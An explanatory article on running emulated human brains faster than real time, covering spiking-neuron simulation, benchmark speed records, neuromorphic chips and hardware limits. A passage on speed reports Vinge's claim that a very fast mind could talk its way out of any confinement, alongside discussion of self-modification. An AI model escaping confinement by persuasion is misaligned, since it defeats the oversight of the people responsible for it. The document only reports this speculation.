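# Running an emulated mind faster than real time, and whether that would let it study its own workings

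## What an emulated mind is and why speed might help it study itself

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out what each of its small parts does, and run a model of all the parts together. If the model goes through the same inner steps as the original, it should behave like the original. Emulating a complete human brain would produce an emulated mind, a person or at least something that acts like one, with the memories, skills and habits of the person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has built an emulated mind, which older texts call an "upload" or "em".

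Writers have speculated about emulated minds since at least the 1980s. Many of them noted that neurons are slow compared with electronics, so a computer might run a model of a brain faster than the brain itself ran, and the emulated mind could do years of thinking in days. Some suggested that it could use those years to find out how it works and then improve itself. Whether it could depends on what exactly the computer would be running.

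### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell. Branches called dendrites carry signals towards its cell body, and a projection called the axon carries signals away. The cell maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down, and without them it drifts back to a resting value. If the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms rush through, producing a spike, a pulse in which the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond.

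The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter. This chemical crosses to the receiving neuron and moves its voltage slightly toward or away from its threshold. The delivery of one spike across one synapse is called a synaptic event. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of neurons respond.

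A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron. If we assume for simplicity that each neuron fires once a second, the brain produces 86 billion spikes and about 10^14 synaptic events every second.

The simplest neuron model that still produces spikes is the point neuron, which has a voltage and a firing rule but no shape. At each small time step, say 0.1 milliseconds, the computer lets the voltage decay slightly, adds the strengths of any synapses that have just delivered a spike, and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is higher, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. One simulated second takes 10,000 steps for every neuron. More realistic models divide each neuron into pieces and track the channels and currents in each one.

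### Emulation and simulation

A program can match what a person says without working anything like that person's brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) formally distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. An update rule f takes the state and the input I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and an output rule g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

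No model of a brain could pass either test if the tests were applied strictly. Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave this way. They use a weaker standard, under which a model should count as an emulation if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. People stay themselves despite that noise, and a model that meets this standard would behave in a way the original brain might have.

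Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt the same distinction in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains too little information to specify the brain that wrote it, and more recording would not help much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience and action would contain under 2 × 10^14 bits. That is about two bits for each synaptic strength, with none left to specify which neurons connect to each other.

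If a language model trained on a person's diary examined its own workings, it would learn how a language model works but nothing about why the diarist was, for example, afraid of dogs. An emulation of that person would find the causes of its own thoughts, which would also be the causes of the person's thoughts, down to the level of detail the modellers chose, and below that level it would find only their simplifications.

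### How much detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels for modeling a brain, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name in the roadmap | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI programs |
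| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain regions as working units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in pieces of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
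| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell these assemblies sit |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Point neurons belong at level 4, but nobody knows which level is enough. Brain emulation rests on the hope that some level between atoms and whole brains behaves in a way that does not depend on the details beneath it, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so one machine can emulate another by copying its bits and ignoring its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and according to the roadmap, emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled turbulence at every level.

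An informal poll at the workshop pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything neurons compute. The poll is weak evidence, since it only recorded the opinions of invited experts, several of whom were already interested in the idea. There is still no agreed answer. *Building Brains on a Computer* is an essay for general readers by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report. It gives a minimum list of what to include: the wiring diagram, the activity of neurons, some cells other than neurons, modulating systems such as hormones, and the changes in wiring that activity causes.

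Finer models of a brain need far more computing power, but coarser ones need more understanding, because someone has to know what a brain region does before writing a program that does the same job. A team that knows little about how brains work can partly make up for it by copying smaller parts, but it would then be running a mind it could not explain.

### Porting a brain

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new computer or rewriting it in a new programming language. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without knowing why it works.

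Hanson supposes that neuroscientists learn to identify small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. They find a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes. Then they take a real brain apart, record the type and state of every unit and every connection, and run the whole model. If the unit models are good enough, the overall behaviour should match the original brain's, though nobody has programmed it in. Hanson thinks such unit models exist because physics and biochemistry act locally and brains keep working despite small disturbances, but admits that finding the models might still be hard.

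The roadmap is based on nearly the same idea, and Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, repeats that the method copies biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". But Sandberg and Bostrom add that modellers need some theory to know which data matter, and some knowledge of large-scale brain activity to check whether the result is right. So the builders would know a lot about synapses and cells but rather little about how these produce a plan, a sentence or a personality.

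Being emulated would give a mind no new knowledge of its own design, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. The emulation would know whatever neuroscience the scanned person knew, and if its makers shared their database, it would also have a complete list of its parts. But the porting argument is attractive because, if it is right, people could build an emulated mind from such a list without understanding how the mind works. Anyone who relies on that argument therefore accepts that a full description of a brain's parts can leave its workings unexplained.

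### Where emulation stands in 2026

No one has emulated a human brain, mainly because there is too little experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe current models as "severely data-constrained". No laboratory has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 cells. Even a perfect map would not be enough, because researchers cannot yet work out how a neuron behaves from its structure. Hanson's argument assumes this knowledge of the "language". There are models of worms and flies that reproduce some behaviour. At human scale, Schons describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that covered all 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of real speed. However, the team extrapolated the wiring from an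 MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, so the run was more a test of hardware than a model of a particular person. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation where one of the 2025 report's authors works, said the scientists estimated that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brain would take three to eight years, and a human one "likely a few decades".

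### The proposal in five steps

Suppose, then, that someone eventually succeeds. The proposal that a fast emulated mind could come to understand and improve itself breaks down into five steps:

1. An emulation can run faster than the brain it models. (See *How a simulated brain is run faster than real time* and *What limits the speed of an emulated human brain*.)
2. The emulated mind's subjective time grows in proportion. (See *How much research a faster mind can do*.)
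3. Its whole state is open to inspection. (See *Recording a running simulation at each level of detail*.)
4. So it can learn how it works. (See *Why a complete record is not yet an explanation* and *What a mind can and cannot learn by studying itself*.)
5. So it can improve itself. (See *From studying the design to changing it*.)

Steps 1 and 2 both appear in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article that the roboticist Hans Moravec adapted from his book *Mind Children*. In the story, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, and the patient wakes to find a control labelled "speed". Turning it up lets the patient think a thousand times faster, so a month's events fill about a century of subjective time (more precisely, a little over 83 years).

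A speed factor of S means that S simulated seconds pass in each real second. At S = 20, one calendar day contains 20 subjective days. At S = 1,000 it contains about 2.7 years, and at S = 1,000,000 about 2,700 years. "Subjective time" here means only simulated time. Some philosophers doubt that anybody would be there to experience it, but Hanson replies that a good enough model must act as if it felt things, since the original did. Only the emulated mind's behavior matters for the question of whether it could do research on itself.

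Even a small speedup could be useful. In the survey *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) points out that a mind running just 10 per cent faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month every year.

More time may not bring more insight. The best-known doubt, and one of the oldest, comes from Vinge (1993). *The Coming Technological Singularity* uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely human but very fast, perhaps a million times faster than the people around it. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought such a mind would be formidable and argued that it could talk its way out of any confinement. But Vinge also asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Speed gives a mind more of the thoughts it can already have. Humans,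 unlike dogs, already do neuroscience, though, so the example does not show whether understanding a human brain takes more of the same thinking or a kind that human brains cannot manage.

An emulated mind might also break down after enough subjective time. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of subjective years at a millionfold speedup. Hanson wondered whether uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after only a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At a millionfold speedup, a thousand subjective years would pass in under nine hours of outside time.

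The clearest early source for step 3 is Hanson, who expected builders to add wiring that lets them cheaply "read out" a brain's current state and "write in" another. Hanson was thinking of backups, travel and copying: someone could save a snapshot of a mind's complete state at one moment and start a second copy from it. The same wiring would be just as useful to a scientist. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, and their reasoning doesn't require the scientist to be outside the computer.

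The writers disagree most about step 4. Moravec hardly needs it, because the robot surgeon in the story already understands the brain's architecture comprehensively before it makes the first cut. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, treats understanding as the main bottleneck and argues that once a program understands its own architecture, it can design new abilities for itself. That claim concerns a "seed AI", a program that people write from scratch with self-improvement in mind, and it does not carry over easily to a mind that evolved and was then ported to a computer. Sotala notes that designers can build an artificial system to be easy to read, and that such a system can even consult its own design documents. Uploads may find self-modification harder, especially if nobody fully understands the human brain by the time they exist. Of these writers, Sotala comes closest to laying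 out the whole chain of steps, and also identifies step 4 as the weakest.

Moravec gave an early and confident account of self-modification. He expects the accelerated mind to begin changing its own program almost at once, first to delay boredom, then to enlarge its short-term memory, and then to enlarge its long-term memory to hold the extra years. He doesn't explain how the mind would know what to change, but in his story the surgeon has already solved that problem. In Hanson's version nobody has solved it, so the changes would be far more dangerous. Yudkowsky, imagining a sudden ability to reprogram his own neurons, expected to "accidentally cripple myself" before getting very far, and was unsure whether a brain working with only its own resources could improve itself much at all.

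Some of that worry applies less to an emulated mind than to a living brain. An emulated mind could restore itself from a snapshot after a bad change, if it or somebody else noticed the damage. It could also use the rest of the computer. Sotala describes making thousands or millions of copies, altering each one differently, testing them all over a long period, and keeping whichever ones do better. This method might not need most of step 4, much as breeders improved wheat for millennia without knowing any genetics. It does need a test that can distinguish a better mind from one that has gone subtly wrong. The testing would have to be long because, as Sotala grants, some changes could cause long-term problems that nobody foresees. Each copy would need a great many simulated years of testing, so the method depends on how fast the computer can run, even though it doesn't require understanding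 the mind.

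## How a simulated brain is run faster than real time

A computer simulates a network of neurons by repeating a short routine that moves the whole network forward by one time step. If a simulated second is divided into 10,000 steps, a computer that finishes them in two seconds runs the network at half real-time speed, and one that finishes them in half a second runs it at twice real-time speed. Speeding up the simulation means computing each step in less time, without changing the model neurons.

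The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, a review of simulator performance, define as

q = T_wall / T_model

where T_wall is the time that passes on a clock in the machine room and T_model is the stretch of biological time that the model covers. The speed factor is the inverse, S = 1/q. A run that takes 25 seconds to cover ten simulated seconds has a real-time factor of 2.5 and a speed factor of 0.4. The speed factor also fixes how long the computer can spend on each step. It has 0.1 milliseconds at real time, 5 microseconds at S = 20 and 0.1 microseconds at S = 1,000. At S = 1,000,000 it would have a tenth of a nanosecond, which is less than one clock tick of today's processors.

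### One step of the simulation

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver.

In the update phase, the computer works out the new state of every neuron. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, give the rule for a point neuron in a form that a program can apply directly. With rounded numbers, and leaving out a few details, it comes to two lines:

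I(next) = 0.82 × I + new input

V(next) = 0.99 × V + 0.00036 × I

I is the current flowing in from the synapses, in picoamperes, and V is the voltage in millivolts above its resting value. The decay numbers come from the neuron's time constants, which are 0.5 milliseconds for the current and 10 milliseconds for the voltage. Over one step of 0.1 milliseconds, the current decays to e^(−0.1/0.5), or about 82 per cent, of its value, and the voltage to about 99 per cent. If V reaches 15 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets V to rest and holds it there for 2 milliseconds, or 20 steps. A typical excitatory spike raises V by only 0.15 millivolts, so a resting neuron would need about a hundred of them almost at once to fire.

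The collocate phase makes compact lists of the identity numbers of neurons that have just fired. The communicate phase sends those lists to the other processors. In the deliver phase, each processor looks up which of its neurons receive input from each neuron on the lists, and the strength and delay of each synapse. Every receiving neuron has a row of storage slots, one for each future step up to the longest delay. The processor adds the synapse's strength to the slot for the step when the spike should arrive, and the update phase reads the slot at that step.

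Each time step requires little arithmetic. In the standard test network of 77,169 neurons, about 25 neurons fire in an average step, and each has about 3,880 outgoing synapses, so one step involves 77,169 neuron updates and about 96,000 synaptic events. An update is a few multiplications on numbers stored next to each other in memory. A synaptic event is a single addition, but its target could be almost anywhere in memory, and fetching it may take the processor much longer than doing the addition.

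Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, measured how sharing caches affected a simulation's speed on an ordinary 128-core computer. A cache is a small, fast store close to the cores that holds recently used data. The researchers spread the work so that each active core had a cache to itself, and the simulation got faster as they added cores, up to 32. The 33rd core had to share a cache with another, and the simulation suddenly slowed down. With 64 cores at work, the processor failed to find the data it needed in the cache 25 per cent of the time if the cores were spread out, and 43 per cent of the time if they were packed together.

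*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication becomes the main bottleneck once a network is too big for one machine. The messages are small and go to many places. In a human-scale run described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the average message held 357 bytes, but network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

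Processors can sometimes simulate several steps between spike exchanges. If the shortest delay in the network is ten steps, a spike fired now can't affect anything for ten steps, so each processor can work ahead by that much. In the standard test network the shortest delay is one step, so the processors must exchange spikes after every step.

### Would faster computing upset the brain's timing?

In 2012 the biologist PZ Myers, who had worked on zebrafish brains, attacked the idea of brain uploading, and in particular the claim that an uploaded mind could be sped up. Advocates had pointed out that axons carry spikes at no more than about 75 metres per second, and that a software mind could move to faster hardware. Myers asked how anyone could turn up the clock without disrupting the interactions between all the parts. Axons, synapses and receptors have different properties, some cells respond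 to phase differences between their inputs, synapses change strength depending on when spikes arrive, and cells tire. He argued that timing is part of how a brain works, so nobody could just make it go faster.

A step-by-step simulator tracks time only with its step counter and expresses every delay and time constant in steps, so running the steps faster speeds up all the simulated processes equally. In a living brain, some processes might speed up while others lagged behind, which would be a serious problem.

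Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through one synapse with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, which the program stores as 15 steps. If A fires at step 100, then in the deliver phase the program adds the synapse's strength to B's slot for step 115. Other inputs have already brought B to just under its threshold, so the extra current pushes it over and it fires at step 120.

The same pair can be simulated on three computers at different speeds. The first takes 2 milliseconds over each step, which is 20 times slower than life, so 30 milliseconds of real time pass between A's spike and its arrival at B. The second runs in real time, and the delay is 1.5 milliseconds. The third runs at S = 20, and the delay is 75 microseconds. On all three, the spike arrives at step 115 and B fires at step 120. A learning rule that strengthens a synapse if A's spike arrives shortly before B fires compares these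 step numbers, so it gives the same result at any speed. B's responses to phase differences and its recovery from fatigue are also the same at any speed, if the model includes them.

The program must ensure that no processor starts a time step before it has received every spike due in that step. Processors therefore wait for each other, which slows the simulation but keeps events in order. In a debate over this point, one participant said that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the computer allows.

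Tests of the standard network support the reply. In 2018 a team ran it 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker, a machine designed at the University of Manchester, and in 2026 Schöfmann and colleagues ran it 22.7 times faster than real time. Both runs matched reference simulations in how often and how irregularly neurons fired, and in how closely they fired together. These statistical checks don't compare individual spikes, but they should have revealed large timing errors.

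Some machines don't wait for a slow step to finish, however. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a simulator that keeps real time on average and one that finishes every step on schedule. Activity in the test network comes in waves, averaging about 25 spikes per step and peaking at 55 excitatory and 38 inhibitory spikes. A machine that can only handle the average will either fall behind at the peaks or lose spikes. Falling behind does no harm to a closed simulation, since the simulated brain can't notice the delay. Losing spikes changes what the network does, so Myers's objection would be fair in that case.

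Myers's second argument holds up better. Brains depend on hormones, organs and senses, and Myers said that unless modellers built a sped-up model of the surroundings too, they would get a brain running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank. At S = 1,000, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would supply one every 33 subjective seconds, and a person who took two seconds to answer a question would seem to take more than half an hour. Another participant in the discussion recalled a related problem from moving an operating system to faster hardware. Software that allows a disk drive a certain number of ticks to get ready can miss the drive's signal if the ticks get shorter and the drive stays the same.

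The remedy is to simulate the body and surroundings as well, and to run them on the same step counter as the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already had sections on both. Myers's critic thought this would take little computation compared with the brain, because a body has fewer connections, and that a world with everyday mechanics would be enough to keep somebody sane. That seems likely, although nobody has measured it for a human brain. A fast emulated mind would then have to live mostly in a simulated place, since everything outside would seem very slow.

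### A square millimetre of cortex

The standard test network is a model of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, in four layers that each contain excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Researchers like it because they can simulate it without scaling it down. Larger pieces of brain have more neurons, but any two are less likely to be connected, so Kurth and colleagues argue that larger networks are easier to simulate in proportion to their size. In 2014 a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of the model's activity. Senk and colleagues collected most of the speed records since then, and Schöfmann and colleagues added the newest.

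| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 computers with 128 ordinary cores each | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 reprogrammable chips | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2023 | 35 reprogrammable chips with a custom router | 0.05 | 20 |
| October 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 22.7 |

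Better software accounts for some of these gains. SpiNNaker, which links thousands of small low-power cores, went from 20 times slower than real time to real time in about a year without new chips. At first each core updated its 80 neurons and also handled every incoming spike, and spikes with delays of more than 16 steps passed through extra cores. Rhodes and colleagues gave these jobs to different cores, and the machine then ran in real time for 12 hours without a break.

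The 2023 speed record came from neuroAIx, a cluster of chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. Its designers built a dedicated router for spikes and sent data from memory straight to the circuits. Senk and colleagues note that the program for ordinary processors takes longer just to pass spikes between computers than neuroAIx takes to run the whole simulation.

Schöfmann and colleagues used chips that the British company Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own fast memory, any part of which it can reach in six clock cycles. The team divided the neurons into 16 source groups and gave each core only the synapses that run from one source group to one target group, so each core receives spikes from only one source group. Four chips were just enough to hold the network, and they ran it 22.7 times faster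 than real time, taking about 4.4 microseconds for each step.

The team then tried eight chips, and the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time, or about 6.4 microseconds per step. Doubling the chips cut the number of neurons per core from 13 to about 7, but updating neurons was already the fastest phase. Moving spikes and looking up synapses took longer. With eight chips, the spikes had to travel further, across more links between chips, and all the cores had to synchronise at every step. There was also little work left to divide. On four chips, the average thread (each core runs six) handled fewer than three synaptic events per step, but the team estimated that the busiest handled about 18, and the others had to wait for it.

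Computational neuroscientists would like to reach 100 times real time, which leaves one microsecond per step. Senk and colleagues report that a message takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern network link and 5 microseconds to cross an older one. On graphics chips, starting a task takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one popular simulator starts four tasks per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time. Extrapolating from past results, the review concludes that specialised digital hardware could plausibly reach 100 times real time if communication keeps up. But the trend is based on few machines, and the speed record has risen by only about a tenth in the three years since neuroAIx.

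### What the benchmark leaves out

The test network does not learn. Its synapses keep the same strengths throughout, so the computer only has to read them, whereas learning synapses would also have to be updated and written back to memory. Senk and colleagues expect learning to make runs slower than the records suggest, and say that researchers still cannot study it in larger models. An emulated mind whose synapses never changed could not form lasting memories, so it would gain little from years of subjective time.

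The test network's neurons also have no shape. A model that divides each neuron into pieces needs far more arithmetic in the update phase. That work spreads easily over many processors, so such a model might gain more from added chips than the test network did. It would still have to exchange spikes, so each step would take at least as long as the exchange.

The model also lacks long-range wiring. It connects neurons at random within its square millimetre and represents other parts of the brain only as background input. Each neuron should receive spikes from 1,500 to 2,900 outside connections, depending on its type. Some of the fastest runs, including the 2023 record, replaced these spikes with a steady current, which takes less computation.

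The accuracy tests also allow shortcuts that would not work for an emulated mind. Senk and colleagues report that a simulator could replace every synaptic strength in the network with the average for its population and still pass one of the main checks. It could also regenerate the connections from a random-number formula instead of storing them. These shortcuts do no harm in a network built at random, but in an emulation the individual synapses would hold a person's memories and habits. A simulator for an emulated mind has to store each synapse separately, as Schöfmann and colleagues did, but for about 300,000 times as many synapses. The published times also usually exclude the time spent recording what the neurons do, which matters for a mind that wants to study itself (see *Recording a running simulation at each level of detail*).

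### Chips that behave like neurons

All these machines calculate how a voltage decays. Engineers can instead build a circuit whose voltage decays that way. BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, has an analog circuit for each neuron and synapse, and uses digital links to carry the spikes. The chips have no time steps. As *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) explains, their time constants come from the electronic components, which react much faster than cells. The first generation typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology. The second, which *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes, runs 1,000 times faster. A network's size doesn't affect the speed as long as the network fits on the hardware.

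Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, ran a reduced version of the cortical test network on a first-generation system, a 20-centimetre silicon wafer holding 384 chips. They simulated a year of biological time in 53 minutes, and the network's firing stayed stable. Setting up the hardware takes about a minute, and simulating ten seconds of biological time takes about ten seconds once reprogramming and changing the inputs are included. The speedup therefore appears only in long runs, so this overhead wouldn't matter for an emulated mind run for years.

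The number of connections limits the size of network that fits on the wafer, so Schmidt and colleagues cut the network from about 77,000 neurons to 7,712, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing input, which kept the firing rates of the neuron groups roughly right.

The hardware's layout limits which networks it can run. A second-generation chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each. A neuron in the test network receives about 3,880 inputs, so it would need 16 circuits, and a chip would hold only 32 such neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full test network would need more than 2,000 chips. Even with enough circuits, there may be no free route across the wafer for some connections. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) estimates how many synapses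 are lost this way for networks of different sizes and densities. An experimenter who cares only about average firing rates can tolerate some lost synapses, but an emulation of a particular person could not lose many and still be a model of that person.

Joining chips brings back Myers's first objection. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes a way to link at least 120 chips, in which a spike takes up to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. On hardware that runs 1,000 times faster than biology, that is 1.3 milliseconds of simulated time. The average delay of an inhibitory synapse in the cortical test network is 0.75 milliseconds, so many spikes would arrive late. A digital simulator could pause until they arrived, but an analog circuit keeps going because it has no step counter to stop. The system's designers therefore treat the delay between chips as the most important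 thing to reduce. Schmidt and colleagues had a similar problem within the wafer and had to lengthen some synaptic time constants because the circuits could not match the short ones in the model.

The analog chips cannot easily slow down. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS designers chose small capacitors to fit more neurons on the wafer and drove them with large currents, and such circuits cannot reach the long time constants needed to interact with the world in real time. An emulated mind on this kind of hardware would have to run a thousand times faster than real time.

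### From a square millimetre to a whole brain

Networks with millions or billions of neurons run much more slowly. Golosio and colleagues simulated a model of 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, mostly devoted to vision, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 graphics chips, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. This was about 340 times slower than the best run of the small circuit, and the network had about 50 times as many neurons and 80 times as many synapses. The macaque run used older chips, so size doesn't explain the whole gap.

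The largest simulation of a whole mouse cortex ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Feng and colleagues describe it as having 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, spread over 145,728 of Fugaku's computers. Its neurons are more realistic than those in the macaque model, but it needed thousands of times as many computers for about the same number of synapses.

The Fudan University human-scale simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. Even without the synapses that the team left out, it would have to run 2,400 times faster to reach S = 20 and 120,000 times faster to reach S = 1,000.

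Feng and colleagues have since simulated more synapses. Their program, CerebroSim, ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 computers of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the broad wiring from brain scans and drew the individual synapses from probability distributions. To save memory, the program can discard the synapses and regenerate them from a random-number formula each time a neuron fires. In one test, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. The method works only because the synapses never change and it doesn't matter exactly which ones exist. The team left out learning because biologists don't yet have enough data to set its parameters across a whole brain.

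Golosio and colleagues store every synapse individually, which is closer to what an emulation would need. They ran a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips. From its memory use, they project that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. They also project how long that network would take to build, but not how fast it would run.

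Supercomputers are better at running bigger brains than at running the same brain faster. As CerebroSim grew from 144 computers to 18,432, with the network growing in proportion, the main part of the simulation kept 91 per cent of its efficiency. This is partly because the program sends long-delay spikes early, while the processors are still busy with other work, so most of the communication adds no time as long as there is enough of that work. When Feng and colleagues kept the network fixed at half a brain and spread it over more computers, efficiency stayed at 93 per cent up to 9,216 computers. At 18,432 it fell to 71 per cent, because the computers ran out of work before the spikes had finished travelling. Schöfmann and colleagues had the same problem with eight chips, and adding computers does not shorten the time a signal takes to cross the machine (see *What limits the speed of an emulated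 human brain*).

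## What limits the speed of an emulated human brain

Transistors switch billions of times a second, while a busy neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. People who expect very fast emulated minds often divide the first number by the second to get a speedup in the tens of millions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one spike and still conclude that "human-quality thinking could be emulated 10,000 times faster on a machine".

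### Why a switch is not a neuron

Some critics took this to mean 1,000 transistor switchings, which would be too few for a single multiplication, because a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. Defenders read it as 1,000 ticks of the chip's clock, with as many transistors working in each tick as the job requires. The second reading fits the book's arithmetic. A chip that ticks a billion times a second can do a million 1,000-tick jobs in that time, 10,000 times the neuron's hundred spikes.

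But a simulator does its work once per time step, not once per spike, and a simulated second has 10,000 steps. At 1,000 ticks per step, a billion ticks cover 100 simulated seconds, so the speed factor falls from 10,000 to 100. A point neuron needs a few multiplications per step, each taking roughly eight ticks, so a dedicated circuit could perhaps finish a step in 40 ticks and reach a speed factor of 2,500. The analog BrainScaleS chips, which have no steps, already reach 10,000 with small networks. The time needed for arithmetic therefore allows speed factors in the thousands, provided that every neuron has its own circuit and the numbers it needs are already at that circuit.

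Fetching numbers from memory takes longer than doing arithmetic on them. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a blog post, makes this objection with figures for Nvidia's A100 chip, whose clock ticks about every 0.7 nanoseconds. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds from start to finish, while a simulator running at S = 1,000 would have only 0.1 microseconds for each step.

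An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine could avoid the waiting if every connection had its own multiplier. The H100, a later Nvidia chip, has about 560,000 multipliers. A language model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many to give each weight its own. The engineer calculated that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain, assuming the brain works in steps of 0.5 to 1 millisecond. If the steps were 0.1 milliseconds and each took about ten clock ticks, as the engineer allowed, a millionfold speedup would need a 100-gigahertz clock, more than 50 times the H100's clock speed.

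An emulated human brain would also have far more connections. Giving each of its 10^14 synapses its own multiplier would take about 180 million H100s, over four times the computing stock that one forecast expects the world to have at the end of 2026. Almost all of the multipliers would be idle at any moment, since a synapse delivers only about one spike per simulated second. Letting many synapses share a circuit would take much less hardware, but their strengths would then have to be fetched from memory, which would bring back the delays.

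### How far a signal can travel

Another commenter doubted that such a large machine could stay synchronized. A single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. The engineer answered that builders would use thousands of separate chips with optical links between them, but those chips would still have to exchange spikes on time.

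The shortest delay in the network sets how often they must do so, however detailed the model neurons are, as *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) points out. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the longest possible cable between two processors is

cable length = 200,000 km/s × shortest delay ÷ S

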